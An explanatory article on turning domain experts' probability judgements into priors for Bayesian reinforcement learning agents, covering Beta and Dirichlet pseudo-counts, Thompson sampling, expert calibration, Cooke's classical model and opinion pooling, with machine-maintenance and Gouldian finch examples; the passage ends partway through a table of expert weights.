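# Prior Elicitation from Domain Experts for Learning Agents

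## What it means to start a learning agent from an expert's beliefs

Prior elicitation means asking experts structured questions and converting their answers into a probability distribution. Statisticians call this distribution a prior because it describes what someone believes about an unknown quantity before seeing new data. A learning agent, a program that improves its decisions by trying actions and observing the results, can start from this prior. Without one, the agent has to learn by trial and error what a mechanic or a nurse could have told its designers beforehand.

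### A machine that breaks

The standard model of repeated decisions is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transition dynamics and rewards. The transition dynamics are the probabilities of each next state, given the current state and the action taken. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on earlier states or actions. A reward is a number that measures how good an outcome is. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest total reward in the long run. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies how an agent can find that policy when it does not know the MDP in advance.

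For example, an agent might maintain a workshop machine that is either running or broken. When the machine breaks, the agent can repair it or replace it. Replacement always works and costs €600. A repair attempt costs €300 and may leave the machine broken. These costs include lost working time, and a repaired machine is as good as a new one. The only unknown is the probability that a repair succeeds. A successful repair saves the €600 replacement cost, so attempting a repair first is cheaper on average when that probability is above one half.

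Researchers use larger versions of this problem as tests. In a benchmark from *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026), the machine has six conditions, from healthy to failed, and the agent can wait, service, repair or replace it. If the agent waits, the machine worsens by one condition with probability 0.35, and servicing cuts that to 0.12. A repair restores full health with probability 0.75. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) has a harsher variant in which even a replacement can fail, and the machine then keeps deteriorating. Benchmark designers choose these numbers, but on a real shop floor somebody has to supply them, and the mechanic is the obvious person to ask.

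### Belief by counting

Call the unknown success probability θ. The agent could store a single estimate, say 0.7, and many agents do. Dearden, Friedman and Andre (1999), in *Model based Bayesian Exploration*, objected that such an estimate ignores how uncertain the agent is. Their alternative was a belief: a probability distribution over all the values that θ might have. Bayes' rule tells the agent how to revise it:

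p(θ | data) = p(data | θ) × p(θ) / p(data)

Here p(θ) is the prior, p(data | θ) is the probability of the observations if θ were the true value, and p(θ | data) is the posterior, the belief after seeing the data. The denominator only makes the probabilities sum to one.

The Beta distribution is a convenient prior for the probability θ that an event with two possible outcomes, such as a repair, succeeds. Beta(a, b) has a density proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1). After a success, Bayes' rule multiplies the density by θ, which gives Beta(a+1, b). After a failure, it multiplies the density by 1−θ, which gives Beta(a, b+1). Each observation therefore adds one to a or b, which is why they are called pseudo-counts (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017, *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling*). The mean of the distribution is a/(a+b), and the distribution narrows as a+b grows.

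Suppose the mechanic says that a repair works 7 times in 10. The analyst, who asks the questions and builds the distribution, could treat this as worth ten observed repairs, which gives a Beta(7, 3) prior, or as worth a hundred, which gives a Beta(70, 30) prior. Both have a mean of 0.70. Suppose five repairs then fail in a row.

| Prior | Mean at the start | Mean after five failures | Failures in a row before replacing looks better |
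|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1), no expert | 0.50 | 0.14 | 1 |
| Beta(7, 3), answer worth 10 trials | 0.70 | 0.47 | 5 |
| Beta(70, 30), answer worth 100 trials | 0.70 | 0.67 | 41 |

Given the same statement from the mechanic, one agent gives up after five failures and the other after forty-one. Which agent does better depends on θ. If θ is 0.7, five straight failures happen only about once in 400 runs of five, and the second agent is right to carry on. If θ is 0.3, the second agent will waste a great deal of money. The expert must therefore supply both a best guess, such as "7 in 10", and a weight for it. The weight is harder to supply because people tend to overrate their own certainty.

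There is more than one way to convert between Beta parameters and observation counts. Poupart, Vlassis and colleagues (2006), in *An Analytic Solution to Discrete Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, treat each parameter minus one as the number of observations, which amounts to adding the data to a flat Beta(1, 1). Under that convention, seven successes in ten trials become Beta(8, 4), with a mean of 0.67 rather than the observed 0.70. The difference is negligible at a hundred trials but noticeable at three or four, so an analyst should settle on one convention before questioning any experts.

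Most actions have more than two possible outcomes. Suppose the analyst splits "running" into "as good as new" and "running but worn". The mechanic might say that, of ten repairs, five leave the machine as good as new, two leave it running but worn, and three leave it broken. The prior is then a Dirichlet distribution, which has one pseudo-count per outcome, here Dirichlet(5, 2, 3). An outcome's expected probability is its count divided by the total. If the next repair leaves the machine running but worn, the belief becomes Dirichlet(5, 3, 3), and the expected probability of that outcome rises from 0.20 to 0.27.

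An agent needs one such distribution for every pair of state and action. Ross and Pineau (2008), in *Model-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Large Structured Domains*, do this for networks of computers that fail and stay down until an operator reboots them. They represent prior knowledge as counts and add one for every observed transition. The counts are easy to update, but a full prior requires many of them. The six-condition machine with four actions has 24 pairs and six possible next states for each, so a mechanic would have to supply 144 pseudo-counts, which is too many to ask for. Poupart and colleagues point out that the dynamics are rarely completely unknown. Often only a few probabilities are uncertain, or several are known to be equal.

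An expert can also help by saying which outcomes are possible. Dearden and colleagues note that an agent with a Dirichlet prior over a large set of states needs many examples to learn that most of them never occur. With a thousand states and a pseudo-count of one for each, an agent that sees the same outcome ten times in a row still gives it a probability of only about 1%. A short list of possible next states removes this problem. But if the analyst rules out an outcome because the expert has never seen it, no amount of data will bring it back, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, and a prior of zero stays zero. Giving unlisted outcomes a small pseudo-count, such as 0.1, keeps them possible.

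### From an answer to a prior

Starting an agent from an expert's beliefs takes two steps. In the first, eliciting, the analyst asks the expert questions she can answer. In the second, incorporating, the analyst converts her answers into the distribution from which the agent starts. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (Mikkola, Martin and colleagues, 2021) defines prior elicitation as both gathering the information and computing a well-defined prior from it, and notes that the analyst can be software. Either step can fail on its own. A mechanic may give a careful answer that the analyst then counts as a hundred trials when it deserved ten. If the mechanic's answer is careless, converting it correctly won't fix it.

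The questions that make sense to ask an expert depend on what the expert's belief is about. For example, "a repair works 7 times in 10" is a belief about dynamics, and it can be expressed as pseudo-counts.

"A day's standstill costs us about 400 euros" is a belief about rewards, so the prior is a distribution over reward values. In the maintenance benchmark, only the rewards are uncertain. The dynamics are fixed, and three possible repair costs and six possible replacement costs give eighteen candidate MDPs. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also assumes known dynamics and unknown rewards. Its agent holds one distribution over the reward for each kind of ground (mud, water, lava) and narrows these distributions by watching an expert move about.

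"After two failed repairs, buy a new one" is a belief about policies. An analyst can turn it into a policy prior, a distribution that makes some actions more probable than others before learning starts. This kind of knowledge is often the easiest for a practitioner to state but the most awkward to use, because advice about what to do already contains beliefs about dynamics and rewards.

### Acting on a belief

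The simplest way to choose an action from a belief is to act on its mean, but this can go badly wrong. Suppose the agent has no expert and starts from the prior Beta(1, 1). If its first repair fails, its mean drops to one third and it buys a replacement at every breakdown from then on. Replacing yields no information about repairs, so the agent never discovers that θ is 0.7. Thompson sampling, which goes back to a 1933 proposal for clinical trials, avoids this. At each decision the agent draws one value at random from its current belief and acts as if that value were true. After the failed repair, a draw from Beta(1, 2) exceeds one half a quarter of the time, and the agent then attempts another repair. Russo and colleagues give an example with three actions. The agent has tried two of them a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and the third only five times, with two successes.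 Thompson sampling then picks them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18, which are also the probabilities that each is the best. It avoids the action that is almost certainly inferior and keeps testing the one it knows little about. In *A Bayesian Framework for Reinforcement Learning*, Strens (2000) applies this idea to a full MDP. The agent draws a complete set of dynamics and rewards, computes the best policy for it, and follows that policy for a whole trial before drawing again. Strens argues that keeping one hypothesis for a while makes exploration coherent.

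The usual measure of such a method is regret, the reward lost compared with always making the best choice. If θ is 0.7, repairing until the machine runs costs an average of 3/0.7, or about 4.3, per breakdown, so an agent that always replaces the machine has a regret of about 1.7 each time. Regret also measures the cost of a bad prior. If θ is really 0.3, each attempted repair loses 1.2 on average. An agent that acts on its mean estimate of θ needs roughly ten attempts to bring that estimate below one half if it starts from Beta(7, 3), and roughly a hundred if it starts from Beta(70, 30). The mechanic's mistake therefore costs about as much as two new machines with the first prior and twenty with the second.

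In principle, an agent could do better than Thompson sampling by planning over its own future beliefs and weighing what it would learn from each action. But the number of situations to consider multiplies at every step. The formula in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues, 2015) gives about 60 million for a six-state machine ten steps ahead. *EUBRL* (2025) still describes exact planning of this kind as typically intractable.

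### When the prior matters

With plenty of data, the prior hardly matters. After a thousand repairs of which 300 succeeded, an agent that began with Beta(7, 3) has a mean of 0.30, and one that began with Beta(70, 30) has a mean of 0.34. Russo and colleagues contrast advertisements on a website, where every visitor is a small experiment, with a highway billboard that changes every few months. For the billboard, the agent's initial beliefs govern most of the decisions it will ever make. The prior also matters when mistakes are dangerous. Poupart and colleagues mention helicopters that crash and mobile robots that collide, cases where learning from scratch is unrealistic and prior knowledge can prevent some of the worst losses.

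A good prior reduces regret in both simulations and theory, though the size of the reduction depends on the problem. Russo and colleagues ran ten thousand simulations with three advertisements whose true click rates averaged about 2%, 1% and 0.5%. Thompson sampling had lower regret and learned faster with priors that matched those rates than with a flat prior. They rightly call the flat prior misspecified, since it amounts to expecting that half of all visitors will click. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues report a theoretical result by Liu and Li for the simplest case, with two actions and two candidate models of the world. If p is the prior probability of the true model, regret over T steps grows like √(T/p) when p is small and like √((1−p)T) when p is close to one. Ignoring constants, raising p from 0.01 to 0.99 cuts regret by a factor of 100.

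### Two histories

Statisticians have worked on elicitation since the 1960s, and Mikkola and colleagues trace it to a 1967 paper by Winkler. They report that most methods fit only particular models, the tools do not integrate with the software modellers use, and there are few success stories to attract funding or researchers. They also say they could not yet offer practitioners very concrete solutions.

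Bayesian reinforcement learning has forerunners from the same decade in the control theory of systems with unknown parameters. It took its present form in the late 1990s, with work by Dearden and colleagues in 1998 and 1999 and then by Strens. It therefore offered a way to incorporate expert knowledge from the start, but researchers worked mostly on planning and exploration. In their 2015 survey, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues wrote that applications lagged well behind theory and that the main open conceptual question was how to embed domain knowledge in the model.

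It has not closed since. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that researchers often just use a normal distribution as the prior over rewards and dynamics. Zighem and Vie (2026), in *Position*, complain that recent work on agents that learn from the history in their input has almost entirely dropped the question of which prior to place over MDPs. Their own remedy bypasses experts and trains a neural network on randomly generated MDPs, so the prior contains nobody's knowledge of the particular task. On a five-by-five grid task, the network needs a median of 6 episodes to converge, against 53 for a strong model-based method and 1,205 for Q-learning, a standard method that builds no model. They say it is an open question when such a prior helps and when it misleads.

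## Asking experts for probabilities and testing their answers

Structured expert judgement means questioning experts by a fixed, documented procedure and using their answers as data. Risk analysts use it when the measurement they need is impossible or would come too late. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) lists among its uses nuclear safety, food-borne disease, ice sheets and the volcano on Montserrat, where it supported decisions through an eruption that began in 1995. In such cases, new data seldom arrive to correct the experts' distributions, so these analysts have had good reason to study how people state probabilities and how often they are right.

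### A session with the mechanic

*elicito* (Bockting and Bürkner, 2025) divides an elicitation into four stages: setup, questioning, fitting and evaluation. SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework by the statisticians Jeremy Oakley and Anthony O'Hagan, is a well-known protocol for running them. The mechanic from the workshop can serve as the expert.

During setup, the analyst decides what to ask and whom. Each question should have a definite answer, so "Of all future breakdowns of this machine, what share will the first repair attempt fix?" is better than "How reliable are repairs?" Cooke and colleagues recommend describing a thought experiment, a measurement that someone could make in principle but not in practice. Falconer, Frank and colleagues, in *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions*, advise recruiting several experts to reduce the effect of any one person's biases.

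The analyst then trains the experts, since most have never had to state a quartile. The analyst explains the terms, lets the experts practise and warns them about common biases, several of which Falconer and colleagues describe. People overestimate the probability of events that come easily to mind, so a mechanic whose last repair failed will tend to overestimate the chance of failure. They also stay too close to the first number they hear, so the analyst shouldn't open with "would you say 70%?". Finally, they spread probability too evenly over categories. This matters for a Dirichlet prior, because splitting "running" into two outcomes may raise the total probability experts give it.

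Then the analyst asks for the median, the value that the true share is equally likely to lie above or below. The mechanic says 71%. He asks her to suppose that the share is below 71% and to split that range into two equally likely parts. She says 61%, which is her lower quartile. The same question about the range above 71% gives her upper quartile, 80%. She therefore considers the true share as likely to lie between 61% and 80% as outside that range.

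Some people find it easier to place chips, as in the roulette method. The analyst draws ten bins, from 0–10% up to 90–100%, and gives the mechanic twenty chips, each representing 5% of the probability. The mechanic puts one chip on 40–50%, three on 50–60%, five on 60–70%, six on 70–80%, four on 80–90% and one on 90–100%.

Software then fits a curve to her answers. The best fit, Beta(7, 3), has a median of 71% and quartiles of 61% and 80%, and it matches every bin to within one chip. Had she given quartiles of 67% and 73% around a median of 70%, the best fit would have been close to Beta(70, 30). The distance between her quartiles determines how many repairs her opinion is worth, so the analyst never has to ask her that question, which she could hardly answer.

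The fitted curve also implies probabilities that she never stated. Beta(7, 3) gives a 9% chance that fewer than half of all repairs succeed and a 5% chance that more than nine in ten do. In the evaluation stage, the analyst reads such figures to her, and she changes her answers if any seem absurd to her. SHELF and a similar tool called MATCH draw the curve immediately, and Falconer and colleagues cite evidence that this feedback helps.

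In a SHELF session with several experts, each expert first answers alone. The group then looks at everyone's distributions, discusses the differences and agrees on one distribution to represent what an impartial observer might believe after hearing the discussion. Talking can bring out evidence that only one expert had, but it also favours whoever argues most forcefully. The alternative is to combine the individual answers with a formula.

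### Asking about outcomes instead of parameters

The mechanic could answer questions about θ because a success rate has a plain meaning. Many parameters have no such meaning outside their model. *PriorWeaver* (Xiao, Oulasvirta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who knows roughly what people in their forties earn, while the model needs a distribution for the effect of education on income at a given age. Joseph Kadane and co-workers argued in 1980 that analysts should ask about observable values in such cases. This is called predictive elicitation, and asking about parameters directly is called structural elicitation. Falconer and colleagues note that predictive elicitation takes more time and work because the analyst has to reason backwards from outcomes to parameters.

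It also has a weakness, because an answer about a few outcomes can reveal little about how certain the expert is. Suppose the analyst asks how many of the next ten breakdowns the first repair will fix, and the mechanic says "seven, give or take two". Part of that spread is chance. Even if she knew θ to be exactly 0.7, the count would have a standard deviation of 1.4. Under Beta(70, 30) it is 1.5, and under Beta(7, 3) it is 2.0. The analyst can therefore barely tell from her answer whether she is completely certain of θ or holds a belief only as strong as a hundred observed repairs would justify. For a hundred breakdowns the three standard deviations are 4.6, 6.4 and 14.5, so a question about a large batch reveals much more about the strength of her belief. Bockting and Bürkner note more generally that experts find outcomes easy to interpret, but that answers about them often constrain the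 prior only weakly.

For realistic models the backward step usually has no formula. Bockting, Radev and Bürkner (2024), in *Simulation-Based Prior Knowledge Elicitation for Parametric Bayesian Models*, replace it with a search:

1. Guess the prior's settings, here a and b of the Beta distribution.
2. Draw many values of θ from that prior and simulate ten repairs with each.
3. Compute from the simulated data the same quantities that the expert stated.
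4. Measure the gap, change the settings so as to shrink it, and go back to step 2.

A first guess of Beta(2, 2) gives an average of 5 successes and a standard deviation of 2.6, which is too low and too wide for "seven, give or take two". Beta(70, 30) gives 7 and 1.5, which is too narrow. Beta(7, 3) gives 7 and 2.0, which matches, so the search can stop.

With many questions, the computer minimises a weighted sum of the gaps:

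L(λ) = Σ wₘ × D(tₘ(λ), t̂ₘ)

Here λ stands for the prior's settings, t̂ₘ for the expert's m-th answer, tₘ(λ) for the simulated counterpart, D for a measure of the distance between them, and wₘ for the importance of that answer. The method adjusts λ by gradient descent, the standard training method for neural networks. The answers can be averages, quantiles or histograms of outcomes, parameters or anything the model can compute from them. The gradient requires smooth functions, so the method uses a continuous approximation when outcomes are counts.

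Bockting and colleagues tested the method on four types of model, without human experts. They chose a "true" prior, simulated the answers of an ideal expert who holds that prior, and checked whether the search recovered it. The first model comes from a psychology experiment on whether people believe statements more readily when they have seen them before. Its prior has 13 settings, and the errors in all of them shrank towards zero. The other three models covered yes-or-no outcomes, counts, and data in groups, the last with partly inconsistent answers. These tests evaluate the search under idealized conditions, because the simulated expert gave nine quantiles for a single quantity and knew the correct model, while a mechanic would do neither. The researchers call trials with actual experts an important next step.

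The Python package elicito implements this approach and comes with two toy examples that use fewer answers. Both model an outcome in three groups with four parameters. The expert gives twelve numbers, which are the quartiles of the outcome in each group and of the share of variation that the groups explain. In the first example, Bockting and Bürkner assumed normal and half-normal priors with seven settings in total, and five runs of the search ended at nearly the same prior. In the second, they used a neural network that could represent a prior of any shape. All five runs again reproduced the expert's numbers and agreed on where the parameters were centred, but the widths of the distributions differed substantially. A prior can therefore match all of an expert's answers and still have an arbitrary weight. Bockting and Bürkner suggest showing the expert the different priors. If she finds some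 of them implausible, the analyst needs more answers. If she finds them all plausible, the analyst can average them.

In PriorWeaver, a tool by Xiao and colleagues, users build an imaginary dataset. They add cases to histograms and link values across variables, for instance to describe a student who studies little, attends every class and scores 70. The software then draws 100 samples of 50 cases each, fits the model to every sample, and turns the spread of the 100 estimates into the prior. It also displays the outcomes this prior predicts, so users can add or remove cases.

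In the user study, 17 people who knew statistics but had never done a Bayesian analysis each worked on two tasks: predicting exam scores from study hours and attendance, and gym members' weight from height and exercise. They did one task with PriorWeaver and the other by placing roulette chips on the model's parameters. With the chips, 15 of the 17 struggled to express what they knew, and ten resorted to guessing. They found it easier to express their knowledge with PriorWeaver (Wilcoxon signed-rank test, |Z| = 3.02, p < 0.01) and rated its final priors as closer to their beliefs (|Z| = 2.40, p < 0.05). This is decent evidence that beginners prefer to think in cases. However, the study measured agreement with the participants' own expectations, not whether those expectations were right. Using 50 cases per sample also fixes the prior's weight at roughly 50 observations, so a hesitant user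 and a confident one who enter the same cases get the same prior.

### How often stated intervals are right

If the mechanic is overconfident, even a curve that represents her opinion perfectly can mislead the agent. Calibration is how closely an expert's stated confidence matches how often she is right. If the mechanic is well calibrated, her 90% intervals contain the truth 90% of the time.

McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv report in *Overconfidence in interval estimates* that people's 90% confidence intervals typically contain the true value only about 50% of the time. They asked information technology professionals and students at the University of California San Diego about both the industry and the university, so that each group was expert in one subject and novice in the other. Experts and novices were about equally overconfident. The experts' intervals were centred closer to the truth,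 but they must also have been narrower, because the experts were no less overconfident.

Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa had found the same tendency in 1969 using quartiles. According to the passage quoted in *an idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), twice as many true values fell outside the interquartile range as inside it, when the numbers should have been equal. Falconer and colleagues cite a finding that as few as 65% of experts' 95% intervals contained the true value.

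The form of the question makes some difference. A study quoted in *How To Survey Confidence* asked experts for a realistic lower limit, a realistic upper limit and a best guess, and then asked how confident they were in the interval. Their 80% intervals contained the truth 68% of the time. Asking people to spread probability over bins may also help, though this seems unsettled. Earlier experiments discussed in the manuscript *Do Belief Distributions Reduce Overconfidence?* (2019) reported that people who did this were less overconfident, and sometimes not overconfident at all.

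An overconfident expert gives a learning agent too many pseudo-counts. If errors are normally distributed and centred on zero, a 90% interval extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the middle, and a 50% interval extends 0.674. If the mechanic's "90%" intervals contain the truth only half the time, the correct standard deviation is therefore 1.645/0.674, or about 2.4 times the one she implied. The number of observations a belief is equivalent to is inversely proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so it falls by a factor of about 6. The table applies the same calculation to the other findings.

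| Type of interval | Stated | Observed | Standard deviation should be larger by | 60 observations are really worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between the quartiles | 50% | 33% | 1.6 | 24 |
| 90% interval | 90% | 50% | 2.4 | 10 |
| 95% interval, lowest figure | 95% | 65% | 2.1 | 14 |
| 80% interval, confidence stated last | 80% | 68% | 1.3 | 36 |

Suppose the mechanic's 90% interval for the success rate runs from 60% to 79%. That corresponds to a Beta(42, 18) prior, which is equivalent to having observed 60 repairs. An agent with this prior would need 25 failures in a row before it preferred to replace the machine. The corrected prior is about Beta(7, 3), whose 90% interval runs from 45% to 90%, and with it the agent would need only five.

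This correction suits an average expert, but applied to a well-calibrated mechanic it discards five-sixths of what she knows. Alpert and Raiffa wrote that telling people to widen their ranges was not enough, because results varied so much between questions and between individuals. Lin and Bier (2008), in *A study of expert overconfidence*, examined roughly five thousand 90% intervals from real risk studies and also found that overconfidence differed significantly between studies, experts and questions. Correcting for each person requires a record of that person's past estimates alongside the true values, which workshops seldom keep.

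### Cooke's classical model

An analyst can create such a record within the session. In the classical model, which Roger Cooke and colleagues at Delft developed in the late 1980s, experts answer the questions of interest along with seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know but the experts do not. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) used seed questions about past changes in food prices and questions of interest about future changes. The mechanic's seed questions might be about repair records from another plant.

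Seed questions have to come from the expert's own field. In an early experiment at a technical training institution, teachers and students did about equally well on questions outside the field, but the teachers did much better on questions within it. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) recommends questions about future events over questions about the past, and notes that using more questions makes the scores more reliable.

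For each seed question the expert states the values that she thinks the truth will fall below with probability 5%, 50% and 95%. These values cut the scale into four ranges, to which she has assigned probabilities p of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. After N questions the analyst computes the shares s of true values that landed in each range, and measures the mismatch:

D = Σ sᵢ × ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

Her statistical accuracy is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds 2N × D. Put simply, it is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly. With ten seed questions, the accuracy is 0.68 if the ranges contain 1, 4, 5 and 0 true values. It falls to 0.014 if they contain 2, 3, 2 and 3, because half of the values then lie outside the 90% intervals.

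The second score, informativeness, measures how concentrated her distributions are compared with a flat one, so narrow intervals score higher. Her weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if her accuracy is below a cutoff. The analyst usually sets this cutoff to give the combined distribution the best score. Narrow intervals can't make up for poor accuracy, because accuracy scores vary much more than informativeness scores. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) examined 33 studies, in which the best expert's accuracy score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's.

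The records of these studies are public. Cooke and colleagues cover 49 studies since 2006, with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. About three-quarters of the experts fail the test of accuracy at the 5% level, whether through overconfidence, bias or excessive caution. An analyst who uses a single expert's distribution without checking it will therefore usually get a badly calibrated prior.

### Combining several distributions

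Once each expert has a weight, the analyst pools the distributions. Linear pooling, which the classical model uses, takes a weighted average of the densities, Σ wᵢpᵢ(θ). Logarithmic pooling raises each density to the power of its weight, multiplies the results, and rescales the product so that it integrates to one.

Suppose two mechanics have equal weights, an optimist with the prior Beta(7, 3) and a pessimist with Beta(3, 7). Both pools have a mean of 0.5. The logarithmic pool is Beta(5, 5), with a standard deviation of 0.15, so it is about as confident as either mechanic alone but centred on a value that neither favours. The linear pool preserves the disagreement, with two peaks and a standard deviation of 0.24. As the agent gathers data, Bayes' rule shifts the linear pool's weight towards the mechanic who predicted the data better. After three failed repairs, the pessimist's share rises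 from 0.5 to 0.89. Analysts can treat experts with entirely different models as rival hypotheses in the same way.

An advantage of logarithmic pooling is that the analyst gets the same result whether he updates each expert's distribution with new data and then pools them, or pools them first and then updates the result. However, Colson and Cooke point out that it concentrates probability where the experts agree, which is risky when most of them are overconfident.

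A third method, averaging the experts' quantiles, is common but worse. If one expert's 90% interval is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the average is 5 to 6, which is just as narrow and overlaps neither. Colson and Cooke report that distributions combined this way failed the accuracy test at the 5% level in 18 of 33 studies. Averaging also makes single estimates less accurate. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of their medians was 533, while the median of the pooled distribution was quite close to 200. Across 570 such estimates, Cooke and colleagues found that the error from averaging medians was typically 1.46 times the error from pooling whole distributions with equal weights.

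### Do the weights beat a plain average?

Writing seed questions takes effort, so weighting experts by their answers to them is worthwhile only if it works better than weighting everyone equally. It did so in 44 of the first 45 studies, measured by the product of accuracy and informativeness. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that this product is also the formula for the weights, and that the researchers computed it on the same questions they had used to derive the weights.

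Later studies address the second objection by testing the weights on questions that were not used to set them. Colson and Cooke review the debate over the results. Robert Clemen left out one question at a time and found that weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng used the same method and found a significant advantage in 28 studies, but none when they later analyzed 40. Colson and Cooke reply that this method is biased against weighting. Leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's score, which gives her more influence over the prediction for that same question. They also note large discrepancies between Lin and Cheng's figures and those from the standard software.

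Their own procedure derives the weights from 80% of the seed questions and tests them on the rest, for every possible split. With ten questions there are 45 splits, each with two test questions. Weighting did better in 26 of 33 studies, and in 42 of 49 after Cooke and colleagues extended the data. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of weighting doing better in 42 or more of the 49 studies would be about two in ten million.

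The remaining objection is to the score used to compare the pools, which multiplies accuracy by informativeness. On new questions, the weighted pools had an average accuracy of 0.43 and the equal pools 0.54. A perfectly calibrated source would average 0.5, so both are reasonably calibrated. The weighted pools scored higher because they were more informative, about twice as much in Colson and Cooke's data, which corresponds roughly to intervals half as wide. The gain from weighting is therefore mostly a sharper prior.

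Researchers also dispute whether good scores reflect lasting skill. Lin and Wang, in *Expert Overconfidence in Probability Interval Estimations*, found less variation between experts than between questions, and concluded that screening experts with seed questions may achieve little. To test whether the differences between experts are only noise, Cooke and colleagues randomly reassigned each panel's answers to imaginary experts, a thousand times per study. If the differences were only noise, the real panel's average accuracy should exceed that of 95% of its scrambled versions in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. Some experts are therefore better than others, although Cooke and colleagues estimate that chance could explain the differences in about a fifth of the panels. The two findings are compatible, since experts can differ reliably and still differ less than questions do.

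The weights for any particular panel are much less reliable than the method's overall record. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, eight experts received some weight in at least one split of the seed questions, and for seven of them it ranged from zero to full weight. In simulations with eight experts and 20 seed questions, *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) finds that optimised weights leave an effective panel of only one or two people. It also proposes a correction for seed questions with related answers, which distort the accuracy score because they amount to fewer independent tests. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applies the method to groups of language models.

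A linear pool with equal weights is a sensible default for an agent that will make hundreds of repairs, since a prior that is somewhat too wide does little harm over that many repairs. If the agent will make only a handful of decisions, a sharper prior helps more, and so do ten or more good seed questions.

### Why few people elicit priors

Mikkola and colleagues give about equal weight to the technical, practical and societal obstacles mentioned earlier: narrow methods, poorly integrated tools and few success stories. They acknowledge that not all of their claims rest on direct evidence. Another practical obstacle is that testing is expensive. A fair trial would need senior experts to use unfamiliar software on modelling projects lasting weeks or months, and enough of them to average out differences in how people build models. Without well-known successes, users don't ask for better methods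 and funders don't pay for them. Many scientists have also long avoided subjective priors for the sake of objectivity.

These obstacles reinforce one another, since a convincing demonstration needs mature software, and mature software needs methods that can handle complex models. elicito makes progress on the first two obstacles, but its published examples use invented answers. The classical model has been used in contracted studies for decades, but Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call it fairly demanding. Cooke and colleagues say the hardest part is finding qualified analysts, who must be able to explain the method to both the experts and whoever commissioned the study.

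## Transition dynamics: four ecologists and a threatened finch

Conservation managers often have to act before anyone knows how a population will respond. They act, monitor the result and revise their plans, a method ecologists call adaptive management. A bird population yields perhaps one observation a year, so the prior matters much more than in a busy workshop. In *MOMDPs*, Chadès, Carwardine and colleagues (2012) studied a population of Gouldian finches in the Kimberley region of northern Australia. Habitat loss, badly managed fire and grazing, and feral cats threaten the species. They asked four experts how the population would respond to four possible actions.

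### Eight probabilities per expert

The problem is a small MDP. The population's chance of persisting is either low or high, and managers can do nothing, improve fire and grazing management, control feral cats, or provide nesting boxes. The reward for a time step is 20 in the high state and 0 in the low state. Every action except doing nothing reduces the reward by 5. For each of the eight combinations of action and current state, each expert gives the probability that the next state will be high.

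The paper describes the experts' opinions but does not include their matrices. Course slides from NIMBioS, an American institute for mathematical biology, work through the finch problem using the probabilities below. The last column follows from the other two.

| Action | Chance of moving from low to high | Chance of staying high | Share of time in the high state if repeated forever |
|---|---|---|---|
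| Do nothing | 0.06 | 0.50 | 11% |
| Fire and grazing | 0.42 | 0.55 | 48% |
| Cat control | 0.38 | 0.59 | 48% |
| Nesting boxes | 0.27 | 0.53 | 36% |

If every action costs the same, as the slides assume, the best plan is to manage fire and grazing in the low state and control cats in the high state. The population is then in the high state 51% of the time. With the paper's costs, doing nothing in the high state instead of controlling cats raises the average reward per step from 5.1 to 6.4. A manager who knew the matrix could work this out in advance, but the four experts gave different matrices.

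Experts 1 and 4 gave similar probabilities, and both favoured fire and grazing management. Expert 2 expected more from cat control and nesting boxes. Expert 3 thought habitat loss and competition within the species were limiting the finch population, so rated nesting boxes highest, but also considered cat control and fire management good.

### One hypothesis per expert

Chadès and colleagues treat each of the four matrices as a rival hypothesis rather than averaging them into one, which would leave the agent no way to find out which expert was right. They call the result a hidden-model MDP. Its state combines the condition of the population, x, which managers can see, with the identity of the correct model, y, which they can't. They assume that one of the four models is correct, that the correct model never changes, that no action affects which model is correct, and that managers observe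 the population's condition without error.

The agent's belief is a weight b(y) for each expert. All four weights start at one quarter, though an analyst could base them on seed questions instead. When action a takes the population from x to x′, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability which that expert gave to the change, and then rescales the weights so that they sum to one:

b′(y) = b(y) × p(x′ | x, a, y) / Σ b(z) × p(x′ | x, a, z)

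The sum is over all experts z. This is how a linear pool updates on data, applied here to whole models of the world.

Suppose the experts put the chance that nesting boxes raise a population from low to high at 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1 (numbers invented for illustration).

| Expert | Predicted chance | Starting weight | After one success | After two successes | After one failure instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
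| A | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.33 |

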